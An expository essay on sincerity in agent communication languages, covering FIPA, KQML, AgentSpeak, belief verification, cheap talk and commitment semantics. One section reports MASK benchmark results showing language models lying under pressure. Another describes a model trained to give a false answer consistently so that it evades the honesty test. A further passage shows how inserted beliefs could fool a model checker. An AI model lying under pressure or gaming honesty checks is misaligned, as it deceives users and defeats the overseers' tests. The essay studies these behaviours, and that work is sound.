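The library lets an agent keep a secret by refusing to answer, so confidentiality is not the best example of a reason to be insincere. If the delivery agent asks whether the bridge is open and the traffic agent does not want it to know, the traffic agent is supposed to send a refusal. But the refusal can itself be a clue. Suppose the police close the bridge now and then for an unannounced convoy, and the traffic agent refuses to answer only on those days. Anyone who asks every morning will soon know the convoy's timetable. The traffic agent can prevent this without lying by also refusing on some ordinary days, but then the delivery vans get no answer on days when there is nothing to hide.

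### KQML's "tell"

KQML, the older message language that Smith and Cohen had criticised for its lack of precise semantics, acquired a similar sincerity condition. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, gave its message type "tell" these conditions:

- Beforehand, the sender believes the content, and knows that the receiver wants to know whether the sender believes it.
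- The act is complete when the receiver knows that the sender believes the content.

(The printed formula has the receiver wanting to know about its *own* belief, which must be a slip. In the corresponding formula for asking, the asker wants to know what the other agent believes.)

A *tell* is complete before the receiver has formed any opinion about whether the message is true, which makes it closer to Smith and Cohen's assertion than to FIPA's *inform*. It also requires the sender to know that the receiver wants its opinion, so a traffic agent that learns of a collapsed bridge can *inform* every van in the city but may not be able to *tell* them all.

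Labrou and Finin also used a simpler formalism. In their semantics, an agent believes something if it is true, or provable, in that agent's own system, and they assumed no further laws of belief. They applied "know" only to the states and actions of agents. The delivery agent can know that the traffic agent believes the bridge is open, but "the delivery agent knows the bridge is open" is not a well-formed statement, so the sincerity axiom could not be written for a proposition about a bridge.

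### How the inform act differs from the axiom

The inform act places a condition on what the sender *believes*, while the axiom restricts what it *wants*. They also seem to differ in that the inform act is meant to produce belief in the receiver and the axiom concerns the receiver's knowledge, but this difference matters less than it appears to. If the sender believes p, and the message does not affect whether p is true, then in wanting the receiver to believe p it also wants the receiver to know p, so it cannot violate the axiom with respect to p. The library's entry for inform does mention an intention that the receiver should "know" the proposition, but FIPA's annex uses "knowledge" to mean believing something or thinking it more likely than not, so an agent can "know" something false.

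The two rules part over particular messages and acts, most of which have come up before.

| Conduct | FIPA's inform | Sincerity axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a mistaken belief | permits | permits |
| Saying truthfully that the barrier is raised, to suggest that a closed bridge is open | permits | forbids |
| Saying "this channel has carried no message today" | permits | forbids |
| Turning a lamp green to suggest that a closed bridge is open | does not apply | forbids |
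| Reserving a slot by announcing that it is reserved | forbids | permits |
| Repeating to an agent what it already believes | forbids | permits |
| Sending a test message that the sender disbelieves and the receiver discards | forbids | permits |

The axiom forbids the message about the channel because its arrival makes it false. The standard permits the message only if the receiver has no belief about the day's traffic, for example because it has just been switched on.

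The raised barrier is the most serious case for a delivery agent. The traffic agent meets every condition in the standard: it believes that the barrier is up, doesn't think the delivery agent has a view about it, and wants the delivery agent to believe it. Everything the delivery agent is entitled to conclude is correct, but the van still ends up at a closed bridge. FIPA placed insincere agents outside the standard's scope, but the traffic agent is sincere by the standard's definition.

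The axiom, however, nearly makes the standard's condition unnecessary. Suppose the traffic agent sends an inform message saying that the bridge is open, and foresees that the delivery agent will use its entitlement to conclude that the traffic agent believes this. Realism and the axiom make that conclusion true in every world the traffic agent has chosen, so, as in Theorem 1, the traffic agent believes that the bridge is open. Agents that obey the axiom and expect others to use their entitlements therefore never inform another agent of something they do not believe, even if no rule about informing forbids it. The reverse inference fails, as the raised barrier shows.

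The axiom gives wider protection than the standard's condition, but the condition is much easier to build into a program. The program only has to look up the content in its own records before sending the message, whereas obeying the axiom would require it to work out everything the receiver might come to believe from the message.

### Whether a standard should require sincerity

In *Some Legal Aspects of Inter-agent Communication* (2000), Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani argue that sincerity is a useful guideline for cooperating agents but should not be part of a standard's normative semantics. The normative part of a standard binds everyone who claims to conform to it, while the informative part only gives advice. They want to distinguish what a statement means in isolation from what it means within a particular conversation or application, and they hold that this distinction reveals the legal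 side of agent communication.

In the bridge example, suppose a van loses an hour because a traffic agent sent an inform message that its own records contradicted. Under FIPA's definition, the traffic agent did not conform to the standard. But the firm that owns the van wants to know who will pay for the lost hour, and that depends on what the traffic agent's owner had promised to provide. A paid service with a contract to report closures accurately has different obligations from a hobbyist's program that posts guesses, but a single condition attached to the word "inform" applies equally to both.

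Pitt and Mamdani had published their alternative a year earlier, in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language* (1999). They argue that defining messages by mental attitudes has fundamental limits, and define them by protocols instead. A protocol is a set of rules about which messages may follow which. For example, it might allow an agreement or a refusal after a request. Their scheme still uses beliefs, but to connect what an agent thinks of a message's content with what it does in response.

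The best defence of the sincerity condition comes from the way ARCOL handles questions. Sadek and colleagues treat "Is the bridge open?" as a request to inform the asker either that the bridge is open or that it is not. Because informing requires belief, the traffic agent can send only the message that matches its opinion, and it has to refuse if it has no opinion. Without this requirement, the agent could comply by choosing either message at random, and the answer would not be worth having.

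The sincerity condition also gives the receiver some basis for trusting a message before it has any experience of the sender. Without the condition, a delivery agent that receives an inform message from a stranger learns only that the stranger wants it to believe something. Even an unenforced rule can be useful here, because it defines which programs are faulty. This defence of the condition would be stronger if the faulty programs could be found, but FIPA acknowledged that it had not solved how to test whether an agent conforms.

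Pitt and Mamdani's distinction suggests an answer to the argument about questions. The requirement that an agent believe what it says could belong to the conversation instead of the message, so that an agent that accepts a question commits to answering with what it believes. An unprompted announcement would carry no such guarantee. This seems the better arrangement for a standard open to any firm, since agents that trade with one another have obvious reasons to mislead and a definition is unlikely to stop them. But the guarantee would have to be binding where it applied, because the delivery agent would gain nothing by asking if sincerity were only advice even for answers.

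The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google launched in April 2025 for communication between AI agents from different vendors, leaves beliefs out of its basic definitions. Its first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed it as the supported version in November. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a message as a turn in an exchange, with a role ("user" or "agent") and one or more parts containing text, files or structured data. Neither this definition nor the rules for sending a message set any condition on what the sender believes. One of the protocol's guiding principles is that agents can work together without sharing their "internal thoughts". If a traffic agent sends "the bridge is open" as text, the delivery agent cannot conclude from the definition of a message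 that the traffic agent believes it.

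## Checking whether an agent believes what it says

FIPA's definition of informing requires the sender to believe its message, but this helps a delivery agent only if someone can find out which senders comply. Suppose two firms each run a traffic agent for the same bridge, and both agents send "the bridge is open" at the same time. The first agent's records list the bridge as open, while the second agent sends the message despite having the bridge listed as closed, because its owner earns a fee for each van. The messages are identical, so no one can tell from reading them which agent broke the rule.

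Looking at the bridge doesn't show whether the sender believed its message. A false message may be an honest mistake, and a sender trying to lie may say something true by accident. A long record of messages can raise suspicion but can't prove insincerity, because for any list of messages about bridges, a sender could have believed each one when it sent it.

FIPA admitted that it had not solved this problem and left it to further work. According to the annex to its message library, an agent's goals and intentions can be explicit entries in its memory or implicit in the assumptions a programmer made when writing a simple database program. If the same is true of beliefs, a tester who inspects the traffic agent may find nothing that corresponds to "believes that the bridge is open".

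### What makes a condition checkable

In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1998), the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge calls the semantics of a message language verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether a program conforms to it. The observer may read the program as well as its messages. The sincerity condition then becomes an ordinary specification, like the requirement that a program never divide by zero. It requires the program to be in a state that counts as believing p whenever it informs another agent of p.

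To check such a specification, the observer needs to know which of the program's states count as believing p, and needs a method for examining every occasion on which the program might send the message. Computer science has many such methods. But nobody has said how to attribute the beliefs and intentions in FIPA's language to an arbitrary program, so the observer can't tell which states count as believing p.

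The search itself can also be hard. Agent Communications Vault's *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, an unsigned summary of Wooldridge's paper, reports that the question is undecidable for FIPA's logic, so no procedure gives the right answer for every program. It also reports that the question is co-NP-complete in two simpler frameworks that Wooldridge constructed. In problems of that kind, a single counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method is sure to rule out counterexamples quickly in large cases. Even a fast method for FIPA's logic would not remove the first difficulty, because the observer would still not know which rows of a table are the traffic agent's beliefs.

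### Knowledge as a program state

Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, defines what an agent knows in terms of its program's local state, which consists of the program's position in its instructions and the values of its variables. Two moments are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same at both. An agent x knows p at a given moment, written K x p, if p is true at every moment of the run that x cannot distinguish from that one. An agent may inform another of p only if K x p holds. The program doesn't need a variable or a database entry for p for the agent to know p.

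In the bridge example, the bridge counts as one more program in the system. On Monday the bridge is open and the sensor reads "open". On Tuesday the bridge is closed, but the sensor has jammed and still reads "open". If the traffic agent is at the same point in its instructions on both days, with the same values in memory, it does not know on either day that the bridge is open. Under Wooldridge's rule, it may not send "the bridge is open" on either day, even though the message would be true on Monday.

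The rule can be checked, but it no longer separates sincerity from accuracy. A traffic agent that passes the test sends only true messages, so the delivery agent doesn't have to judge its competence. An agent that fails may have lied or had a faulty sensor. Smith and Cohen's sincere but mistaken agent does not conform to this language. It could conform by sending "my sensor reads open" instead, because Wooldridge assumes that a program knows the values of its own variables.

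To allow honest mistakes, a designer could loosen the definition so that x believes p if p is true at every *normal* moment that x cannot distinguish from the present one. If "normal" means that the sensors work, the traffic agent falsely believes on Tuesday that the bridge is open. Beliefs defined this way are introspective, and they are consistent as long as every local state occurs at some normal moment. They therefore satisfy the assumptions about belief in Cohen and Levesque's logic. However, someone has to decide which moments are normal, and an owner who profits from the traffic agent's false messages has an interest in how that is decided.

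Wooldridge illustrates the method with an eight-line program. It sets a variable x to 5. One line would inform another agent that x is not 5, but the line before it makes the program skip that message whenever x is 5, so the message is never sent. The program then promises not to say that x is greater than 6 until x is 7, counts up to 7, and says it. The program conforms, although a tester who only searched its text for false statements would have rejected it. Proving by hand that it conforms is straightforward but lengthy, even for eight lines.

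### Searching every run

Software can do the search instead. *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) describes MABLE, a programming language whose agents keep explicit sets of beliefs, desires and intentions. The programmer writes a claim about the system, and a model checker called SPIN generates every possible run and looks for one that violates the claim.

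In Wooldridge and colleagues' test system, an agent records the beliefs that a is 10, b is 2 and c is 5. It then picks one arbitrarily and sends it to another agent. The checker confirmed that whenever the agent is about to inform the other that a is 10, it believes that a is 10. When they deleted the line in which the agent records its belief about a, but left the message in place, this claim failed.

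An agent can pass this check while honestly mistaken, which Wooldridge's earlier language did not allow. In MABLE, a belief is an entry in a set of facts, and it can go out of date when another agent changes the variable it describes. A traffic agent that saw an open bridge at eight and reports it open at nine passes the check even if the bridge closed at half past eight.

MABLE also lets a designer enforce sincerity instead of testing for it. If the definition of "inform" includes belief as a precondition, the sending agent waits until it believes the content before sending the message. A traffic agent that never believes the bridge is open therefore waits forever and never runs the part of its program that follows the message.

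The checker has to generate every run, so it can handle only finite systems that take no outside input while running. To check a traffic agent, a programmer has to replace the real sensor with a program that supplies readings. The result covers only the situations that program can produce.

A dishonest programmer could also evade the check easily. In the test system, one line of code was enough to give the agent its belief. The owner of the fee-earning traffic agent could keep the real state of the bridge in an ordinary variable, use that variable to route its own trucks, and add a line that writes "the bridge is open" into the belief set just before each message. The checker would then find a matching belief for every message, because it tests whether messages match what the language labels as beliefs, not whether the agent really holds those beliefs.

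### One message in AgentSpeak

AgentSpeak, a language that Anand Rao introduced in 1996, helps somewhat with checking whether an agent believes what it says, because its beliefs can be labelled with their source. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) sets out exact rules for what happens when AgentSpeak agents exchange messages. A belief is an entry in the agent's belief base. The entry open(bridge)[percept] means that the agent perceived that the bridge is open. The entry open(bridge)[traffic] means that an agent named "traffic" said so, and open(bridge)[self] means that the agent's own program added the entry.

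Suppose the traffic agent has this plan:

```
+open(B) : client(D) <- .send(D, tell, open(B)).
```

When the agent comes to believe that some bridge B is open, and it believes that D is a client, it tells D that B is open. With the delivery agent as a client, a message goes through these steps:

1. The sensor reports an open bridge. The entry open(bridge)[percept] goes into the traffic agent's belief base, and the agent registers the change as an event.
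2. The agent selects the event and finds that the plan matches it. Its belief base also contains client(delivery), so it adopts the plan.
3. The agent executes the sending instruction. By the rule ExecActSnd, a message goes into its outbox with an identifier, the name of the addressee, the type "tell" and the content open(bridge).
4. By the rule MsgExchg, the message moves to the delivery agent's inbox, where the sender's name replaces the addressee's.
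5. The delivery agent selects the message and applies a test that its own designer wrote, for example whether the traffic agent is a relevant source on bridges. If the message fails, the agent discards it.
6. If the message passes, the rule Tell adds open(bridge)[traffic] to the delivery agent's belief base. This is a new event, which may trigger a plan to send the van.

An observer can check whether the traffic agent was sincere by looking in its belief base at step 3. If open(bridge) is there, the agent believed what it said. The source note shows whether the belief came from the sensor or from a line of the program. If the entry is marked [self], the observer can read the part of the program that added it to see whether the agent was cheating or, as may be the case, only recording a conclusion it had drawn.

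ExecActSnd does not check the belief base, so a programmer can write a plan that tells clients the bridge is open whatever the agent believes. Even the honest plan above can make the agent say something it no longer believes. An AgentSpeak agent executes one step of one plan in each cycle, so it may do other work between steps 1 and 3. If the sensor reports in the meantime that the bridge has closed, the entry is removed from the belief base but the plan continues. Adding open(B) to the plan's conditions makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because the agent checks those conditions when it adopts the plan, and the belief can change before it sends the message.

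Answers to questions, by contrast, are built directly from the belief base. If the delivery agent asks whether the bridge is open and the traffic agent accepts the question, the traffic agent replies "tell" if its belief base contains that entry and "untell" if it doesn't. ("Untell" means only that the agent lacks the belief, not that it thinks the bridge is closed.) This rule guarantees that answers are sincere, while the sincerity of an unprompted announcement depends on the plan that produced it. This is close to the arrangement that seemed best for an open standard, in which an agent that accepts a question commits to answering with what it believes.

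A belief that one can look up is also simpler than belief as Cohen and Levesque's logic defines it. An AgentSpeak agent believes what matches an entry in its belief base, so it does not believe every consequence of its beliefs. The definition of a belief base also allows it to contain both open(bridge) and closed(bridge), because the interpreter treats the two as unrelated. Theorem 1 relies on consistent beliefs, so a designer cannot assume without further work that it holds for an AgentSpeak program.

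### Closed programs and other languages

The method needs access to the belief base. If the traffic agent's owner keeps the program closed, the delivery agent can only read the traffic agent's messages. A log of the belief base would help only if the delivery agent had reason to trust it, and an owner willing to send false messages may also be willing to supply false logs. If the owner publishes the source code, the delivery agent may still doubt that the published program is the one running.

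The method also needs a definition of belief for each agent language, so a city with traffic agents in six languages would need six definitions. Vieira and colleagues accept that their approach formally applies only to AgentSpeak, though designers of other languages could follow its example. They describe an old program inside a wrapper that translates its output into KQML or FIPA messages. Other agents can exchange messages with it, but nobody can prove that it is sincere, because there is no definition of when the old program believes something. Partly for such reasons, some theorists prefer to define messages by the public commitments they create.

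### Language models

A traffic agent built on a large language model has no belief base in this sense. What the model learned in training is spread over a very large number of parameters, and none of them is labelled "the bridge is open". One can still ask the agent questions in different circumstances and compare its answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to score lying separately from error.

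Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. The other 500 are held back to detect models that have been fitted to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test has three stages:

- A "pressure prompt", written by a person, puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose, such as a press release or a grant proposal.
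- Separately, the testers ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief.
- Another language model works out which answer each response gives, and a program compares them. On 150 examples that people also labelled by hand, the final verdicts agreed 86.4% of the time.

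The neutral answer counts as the belief. Comparing it with the facts measures accuracy, and comparing it with the statement under pressure measures honesty. For a bridge that is in fact closed, the possibilities are these:

| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | closed | yes | no |
| closed | open | yes | yes |
| open | open | no | no |
| open | closed | no | yes, although the statement is true |

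A benchmark that only compared statements with the facts would treat the second and third rows alike. It would also reward the last.

Models often lied. The table gives results for five models, as percentages of all examples. The last column is calculated from the first two and leaves out cases where the model evaded the question, refused or had no belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Accurate | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
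|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 72.5 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 78.6 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 72.1 | 56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 82.2 | 36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 49 |

These models date from early 2025 or before, so their rates are weak evidence about current models. The relation between training compute and honesty may stay relevant for longer. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that the computing power used in training had a rank correlation (on a scale from −1 to 1) of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more computing power knew more but tended to lie more often.

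Part of the second result comes from how the score is calculated. A model's honesty score is the share of examples on which it does not lie, so examples on which it has no belief count as honest. Llama 3.2 1B has the lowest lie rate in the table mostly because it rarely had both a consistent belief and a definite statement. When it had both, it lied about half the time, more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief, and the negative correlation became weaker. It disappeared when they also ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as failure. There is therefore good evidence that larger models were not more honest, but weaker evidence that they were less honest.

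When Ren and colleagues began each prompt by telling the model Llama-2-7B to be honest and truthful, its honesty score rose by 12.2%, but it still lied on some examples.

### Whether the neutral answer is a belief

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute whether language models believe anything. They use "belief" to mean an answer that a model gives without pressure and keeps to across related questions. To support this usage, they point out that a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also direct a traveller there when asked the way to the capital. They also found that larger models gave consistent answers more often.

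A neutral answer is also a message, so it can be insincere too. Suppose a toll company trains a model to say that the company's bridge is open, no matter who asks or how. The model will say "open" both when asked neutrally and under pressure, so it will score as honest even if it believes the bridge is closed. The indirect questions help if the training did not cover them, just as a traffic agent might reveal what it believes by where it sends its own trucks. Better evidence would come from tasks in which the model does worse if it acts on the false answer.

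After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues checked their verdicts by asking it whether what it had said was true, in wording meant to release it from its role. Its replies agreed with their verdicts in 83.6% of the cases they had scored as honest or as lies. This makes it less likely that the answers scored as lies came from confusion, but the check relies on another answer from the same model.

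In one of the benchmark's six categories, *situation-provided facts*, the model's instructions contain the relevant facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, also describes the category this way. A traffic agent that receives sensor readings in its instructions would belong here. The testers ask no neutral question for this category. This comes closest to looking up an entry in AgentSpeak, because the testers supply the information themselves, but they still have to assume that the model accepted it.

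The benchmark also does not measure the sender's aims. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept, but they build the intention into the scenarios instead of testing for it. They also exclude deception by omission. MASK therefore tests the rule "assert only what you believe", not the sincerity axiom. If a model believes that the bridge is closed and answers only that the barrier is raised, the benchmark would record an evasion because the model gave no clear answer about the bridge. It would do so even if the model chose those words to bring the van to the bridge.

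## Agents with conflicting interests

If a traffic agent words its messages to bring vans to a closed bridge, its owner probably profits from the mistake. In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that a message language that assumes sincerity is useless among such agents. He was referring to ARCOL and the FIPA standard, and his examples were electronic commerce and negotiation, where each side can gain by misleading the other. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, was still teaching that FIPA's definitions assume sincerity and cooperation. The objection applies more strongly to Smith and Cohen's theory, in which an insincere agent cannot exist.

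A theory can drop the assumption of sincerity and still describe agents by their beliefs and goals. *A theoretical framework for computer models of cooperative dialogue, acknowledging multi-agent conflict* (Galliers, 1989) extended Cohen and Levesque's theory to agents in conflict, which decide for themselves what to reveal and what to accept. Galliers tested the framework on a record of a trade union negotiation and on a scene from *Othello*. Such a theory can describe a traffic agent that lies, but the delivery agent then has to consider what the sender stands to gain from each message.

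### Delivery agents that hide letters

In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989) calculated what a negotiating agent can gain by lying. Two delivery agents, A and B, each start at the post office with a bag of letters and have to return there. Each agent's only concern is to walk as little as possible, so they may benefit from exchanging letters before they set out. An agent's gain from a deal is the distance it saves compared with delivering its own letters alone.

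In one of their examples, the streets form a ring of eight blocks, with corners numbered clockwise from 0, the post office, to 7. A has letters for corners 1 and 5, and B has one for corner 4. Alone, each would walk eight blocks. But one agent can deliver all three letters by walking once round the ring, so if both are honest, they toss a coin for the job. Each then expects to walk four blocks and gains four.

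Now suppose A hides the letter for corner 1 and says that its only letter is for corner 5. To deliver that letter alone, A would have to walk six blocks, since corner 5 is three blocks from the post office the other way round. A can therefore refuse to walk the whole ring, which is eight blocks. B has to walk the whole ring anyway and can pass corner 5 on the way. The only deal that leaves no possible saving unused and neither agent apparently worse off is for B to deliver both declared letters. A then secretly walks the two blocks to corner 1 and back, and gains six blocks instead of four. B gains nothing and never finds out about the hidden letter.

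A breaks the sincerity axiom because it wants B to believe something that A thinks is false. A could achieve the same result without a false statement by saying that it has a letter for corner 5 and letting B assume that it has no others. FIPA's condition for informing would permit that message.

An agent can also invent letters. Suppose both agents have letters for the same two addresses, one a block away and the other two blocks away in the opposite direction. Honest agents toss a coin for the shorter trip, and each gains three blocks on average. If A falsely claims to have another letter for an address far beyond the nearer one, B will not agree to go that way, so A gets the short trip for certain and gains four blocks.

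### Making honesty pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein remedied this by changing the negotiation rules to let the agents bargain over probabilities. One agent takes all the declared letters, and the odds of being that agent are set so that both have the same expected gain.

Return to the ring, with A hiding the letter for corner 1, and let π be the probability that A has to walk the ring. Judged by what the agents have declared, A gains 6 − 8π and B gains 8 − 8(1 − π), which is 8π. These are equal when π is 3/8. By declaring less work, A has improved its odds from 1/2 to 3/8. But when B gets the job, A still has to make its secret trip of two blocks, so it expects to walk

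3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 blocks

| What A declares | Deal | A's expected walk | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both letters | a fair coin decides who walks the ring | 4 | 4 |
| One letter, without bargaining over odds | B takes both declared letters | 2 | 6 |
| One letter, with bargaining over odds | A walks the ring with probability 3/8 | 4.25 | 3.75 |

The lie now leaves A a quarter of a block worse off. Inventing letters becomes risky too, because B may end up with the whole job and ask A to hand over a letter that does not exist. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed an unlimited penalty for a liar who is caught. They proved that no lie is both profitable and safe from discovery if the agents always settle on one of these all-or-nothing deals.

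The penalty does not deter an agent that can quickly write the missing letter when B asks for it. *The case of the lying postman*, a sequel, covers these decoy letters and again finds negotiations in which hiding letters benefits an agent. A designer therefore has to prove, for each kind of negotiation and each kind of lie, that an agent gains nothing by lying. Where such a proof exists, it covers agents from any firm, because it relies on their self-interest, not their good faith.

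### A sender with a small bias

The delivery agent that receives "the bridge is open" has no letters to bargain with, and the traffic agent pays nothing to send the message. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) presents the standard model, and *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through a simple version.

In terms of the bridge, suppose the delay at the crossing is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 minutes. The traffic agent knows the delay, and the delivery agent has to decide how much time to allow for it. Measure both on a scale from 0 to 1, with t for the delay and a for the allowance. The delivery agent wants the two to match. The city, which runs the traffic agent, wants vans to allow ten minutes more than they need, because late drivers speed. The losses that the two agents try to keep small are

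- (a − t)² for the delivery agent
- (a − t − 0.1)² for the traffic agent

Although this conflict is mild, the traffic agent cannot just report the true delay and be believed. If the delivery agent believed every report, the traffic agent would add ten minutes to the reported delay, and if the delivery agent then subtracted ten, the traffic agent would add twenty.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither agent would do better by changing its own. Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium the sender effectively divides the range into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.)

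Suppose there are two messages, "short" for delays below some cut c and "long" for delays above it. The delivery agent responds to each with the middle of the interval, which is c/2 for "short" and (1 + c)/2 for "long". When the delay is exactly c, the traffic agent must be indifferent between the two messages, so the allowance it wants must lie halfway between these responses:

c + 0.1 = c/2 + 1/4

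This gives c = 0.3. The traffic agent says "short" for delays under 30 minutes, and the delivery agent allows 15 minutes. For longer delays, the traffic agent says "long" and the delivery agent allows 65. If the delay is 31 minutes, the traffic agent wants an allowance of 41, which is closer to 65 than to 15, so it says "long". If the delay is 29 minutes, it wants 39, which is closer to 15, so it says "short".

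Three messages are impossible. By the same reasoning about indifference, each interval must be 0.4 longer than the one below it, so three intervals would have a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the whole range has length 1. With a bias of one minute there could be up to seven messages, and with a bias of 25 minutes or more no equilibrium is informative.

The table shows how far the allowance typically is from what each agent wanted, as a root mean square in minutes.

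| | Delivery agent | Traffic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery agent ignores all messages | 28.9 | 30.6 |
| Two messages, cut at 30 minutes | 17.6 | 20.2 |
| Delivery agent learns the exact delay | 0 | 10 |

In the two-message equilibrium, the delivery agent loses information but is not deceived. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that the receiver's beliefs in an equilibrium accurately reflect how the sender behaves. When the delivery agent receives the message "long", it correctly believes that the delay is between 30 and 100 minutes. The traffic agent also believes this and wants the delivery agent to believe it, so the message complies with the sincerity axiom.

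Both agents prefer the two-message equilibrium to no communication, but they may not reach it, because there is always another equilibrium in which the traffic agent sends random messages and the delivery agent ignores them. Wolitzky describes a result that favours the informative equilibrium. If lying carries even a small penalty and both agents take larger numbers to mean longer delays, only the equilibrium with the most messages remains.

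A sender that could not lie would do much better. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with models in which agents can withhold information but not lie. Suppose the traffic agent is sincere in this sense and the delivery agent knows it. If the traffic agent observes a delay of 40 minutes, it cannot claim more, and it would not want to claim less because it prefers a larger allowance. It therefore says "the delay is at least 40 minutes", and the delivery agent can infer that the delay is exactly 40.

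This puts the agents in the last row of the table, where even the traffic agent's typical miss falls from 20.2 minutes to 10. A biased sender can therefore benefit from being unable to lie, but only if the receiver knows about the restriction, and telling the receiver about it is more cheap talk.

Another way to get the truth is to ask two biased traffic agents and punish any disagreement with something both dislike, such as cancelling the trip. Neither agent then gains by lying if the other tells the truth. Wolitzky notes that a suitable punishment may not exist. The two agents could also agree on the same lie, and a single honest mistake would trigger the punishment.

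### Messages as public commitments

A biased sender can gain from being constrained, so one might build the constraint into the meaning of its messages. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, defines messages by the commitments that senders take on in public. Each commitment has a debtor who makes it, a creditor to whom it is made, and a context, the group in which it holds. The commitment does not depend on what the debtor was thinking. For example, raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid whether or not the person meant to bid.

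Singh borrows from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas the idea that a speaker makes several claims at once. A traffic agent that informs a delivery agent that the bridge is open commits itself to three things:

- The bridge is open.
- The traffic agent believes that it is open.
- The traffic agent has reason to know this.

The agent makes the last commitment to the whole group. Singh's formula for this commitment requires the content to be true in every situation similar to one in which the agent sends the message, so a lucky guess does not satisfy the formula. The table shows how the three commitments apply to cases from earlier sections.

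| Case | Bridge is open | Sender believes it | Sender has reason to know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensor, honest report | kept | kept | kept |
| Good sensor fails, bridge closed | broken | kept | broken |
| Jammed sensor, bridge happens to be open | kept | kept | broken |
| Lie, bridge closed | broken | broken | broken |
| Lie, bridge open after all | kept | broken | broken |

In this scheme, the sender is obliged to be sincere, but the theory does not assume that it is. Singh accepts that the commitment about belief is the hardest to check, and concludes that agents in an open system cannot rely on it. They can check the other two by looking at the bridge or appealing to an authority recognised by the group.

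### The life of a commitment

Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti's *A Communicative Act Library in the context of Artificial Institutions* describes what happens to a commitment after the message is sent. It keeps the names of many FIPA message types but defines each type by its effect on commitments. Suppose the traffic agent tells the delivery agent at 8:40, "the bridge will be open at nine".

1. By a convention that both agents accept, sending this text counts as informing. It creates a commitment with the traffic agent as debtor, the delivery agent as creditor and "the bridge is open at nine" as content. The commitment is *pending*, which means that it is in force.
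2. Until nine the content is neither true nor false, and the commitment stays pending.
3. At nine, if the bridge is open, the commitment becomes *fulfilled*. If the bridge is closed, it becomes *violated*.
4. At any time before that, the delivery agent can declare the commitment *cancelled*.

The traffic agent cannot cancel its commitment, because a debtor can do so only while the commitment is *unset*, as when somebody has requested an action and the debtor has not yet agreed. If the traffic agent learns at 8:50 that the bridge is about to close, it can send a correction, but this creates a new commitment without removing the original. Unless the delivery agent releases it from the original commitment, the traffic agent will be in violation at nine even though it gave ten minutes' warning. A designer who wants to encourage corrections should therefore add a rule that a prompt correction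 cancels the original commitment, or at least reduces the penalty.

Fornara and colleagues' basic scheme does not forbid or punish anything. Penalties come from the rules of particular institutions, such as an auction house. Within these institutions, they distinguish two ways an agent can go wrong. An agent without the authority to open an auction cannot open one by saying so. If an agent has the authority but breaks the rules, the auction does open, and the agent may face a sanction. This matches Austin's distinction between misfires and abuses. Fornara and colleagues' definition of informing, unlike FIPA's, treats a lie as an abuse, so a liar has still informed the receiver and is bound by what it said.

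In 2006, Benoit Gaudou, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin proposed a scheme that stays closer to the vocabulary of belief. It describes what is *grounded*, meaning publicly established between the agents, whether or not anyone privately believes it. After the traffic agent's message, it is grounded that the traffic agent believes the bridge is open. The agent may not actually believe this, but it cannot deny believing it without contradicting its own public record. Any observer with a copy of the messages can see the contradiction without inspecting the bridge or the agent's program. Grounding does not by itself make the traffic agent liable for anything.

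### Demanding reasons

An agent can test what it has been told without waiting to see whether it turns out to be true. *When is it okay to lie?*, by Sklar, Parsons and Davies, builds on dialogue systems in which each agent has a private set of beliefs and a public *commitment store*, a list of the statements it has made and must be ready to defend. An agent that receives an assertion can accept it or challenge it. If challenged, the other agent must give its reasons, which the receiver can challenge in turn.

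Earlier versions of these systems did not let agents assert anything they disbelieved. Sklar and colleagues wanted to allow some lies, such as a teacher giving a wrong answer so that a pupil will explain the error. They could not add a message type for lying, because its name would reveal the lie. Instead, they gave the liar an extra set of statements that it does not believe but can use as reasons. It may lie by asserting p if its real beliefs support ¬p and the extra statements would make a good case for p.

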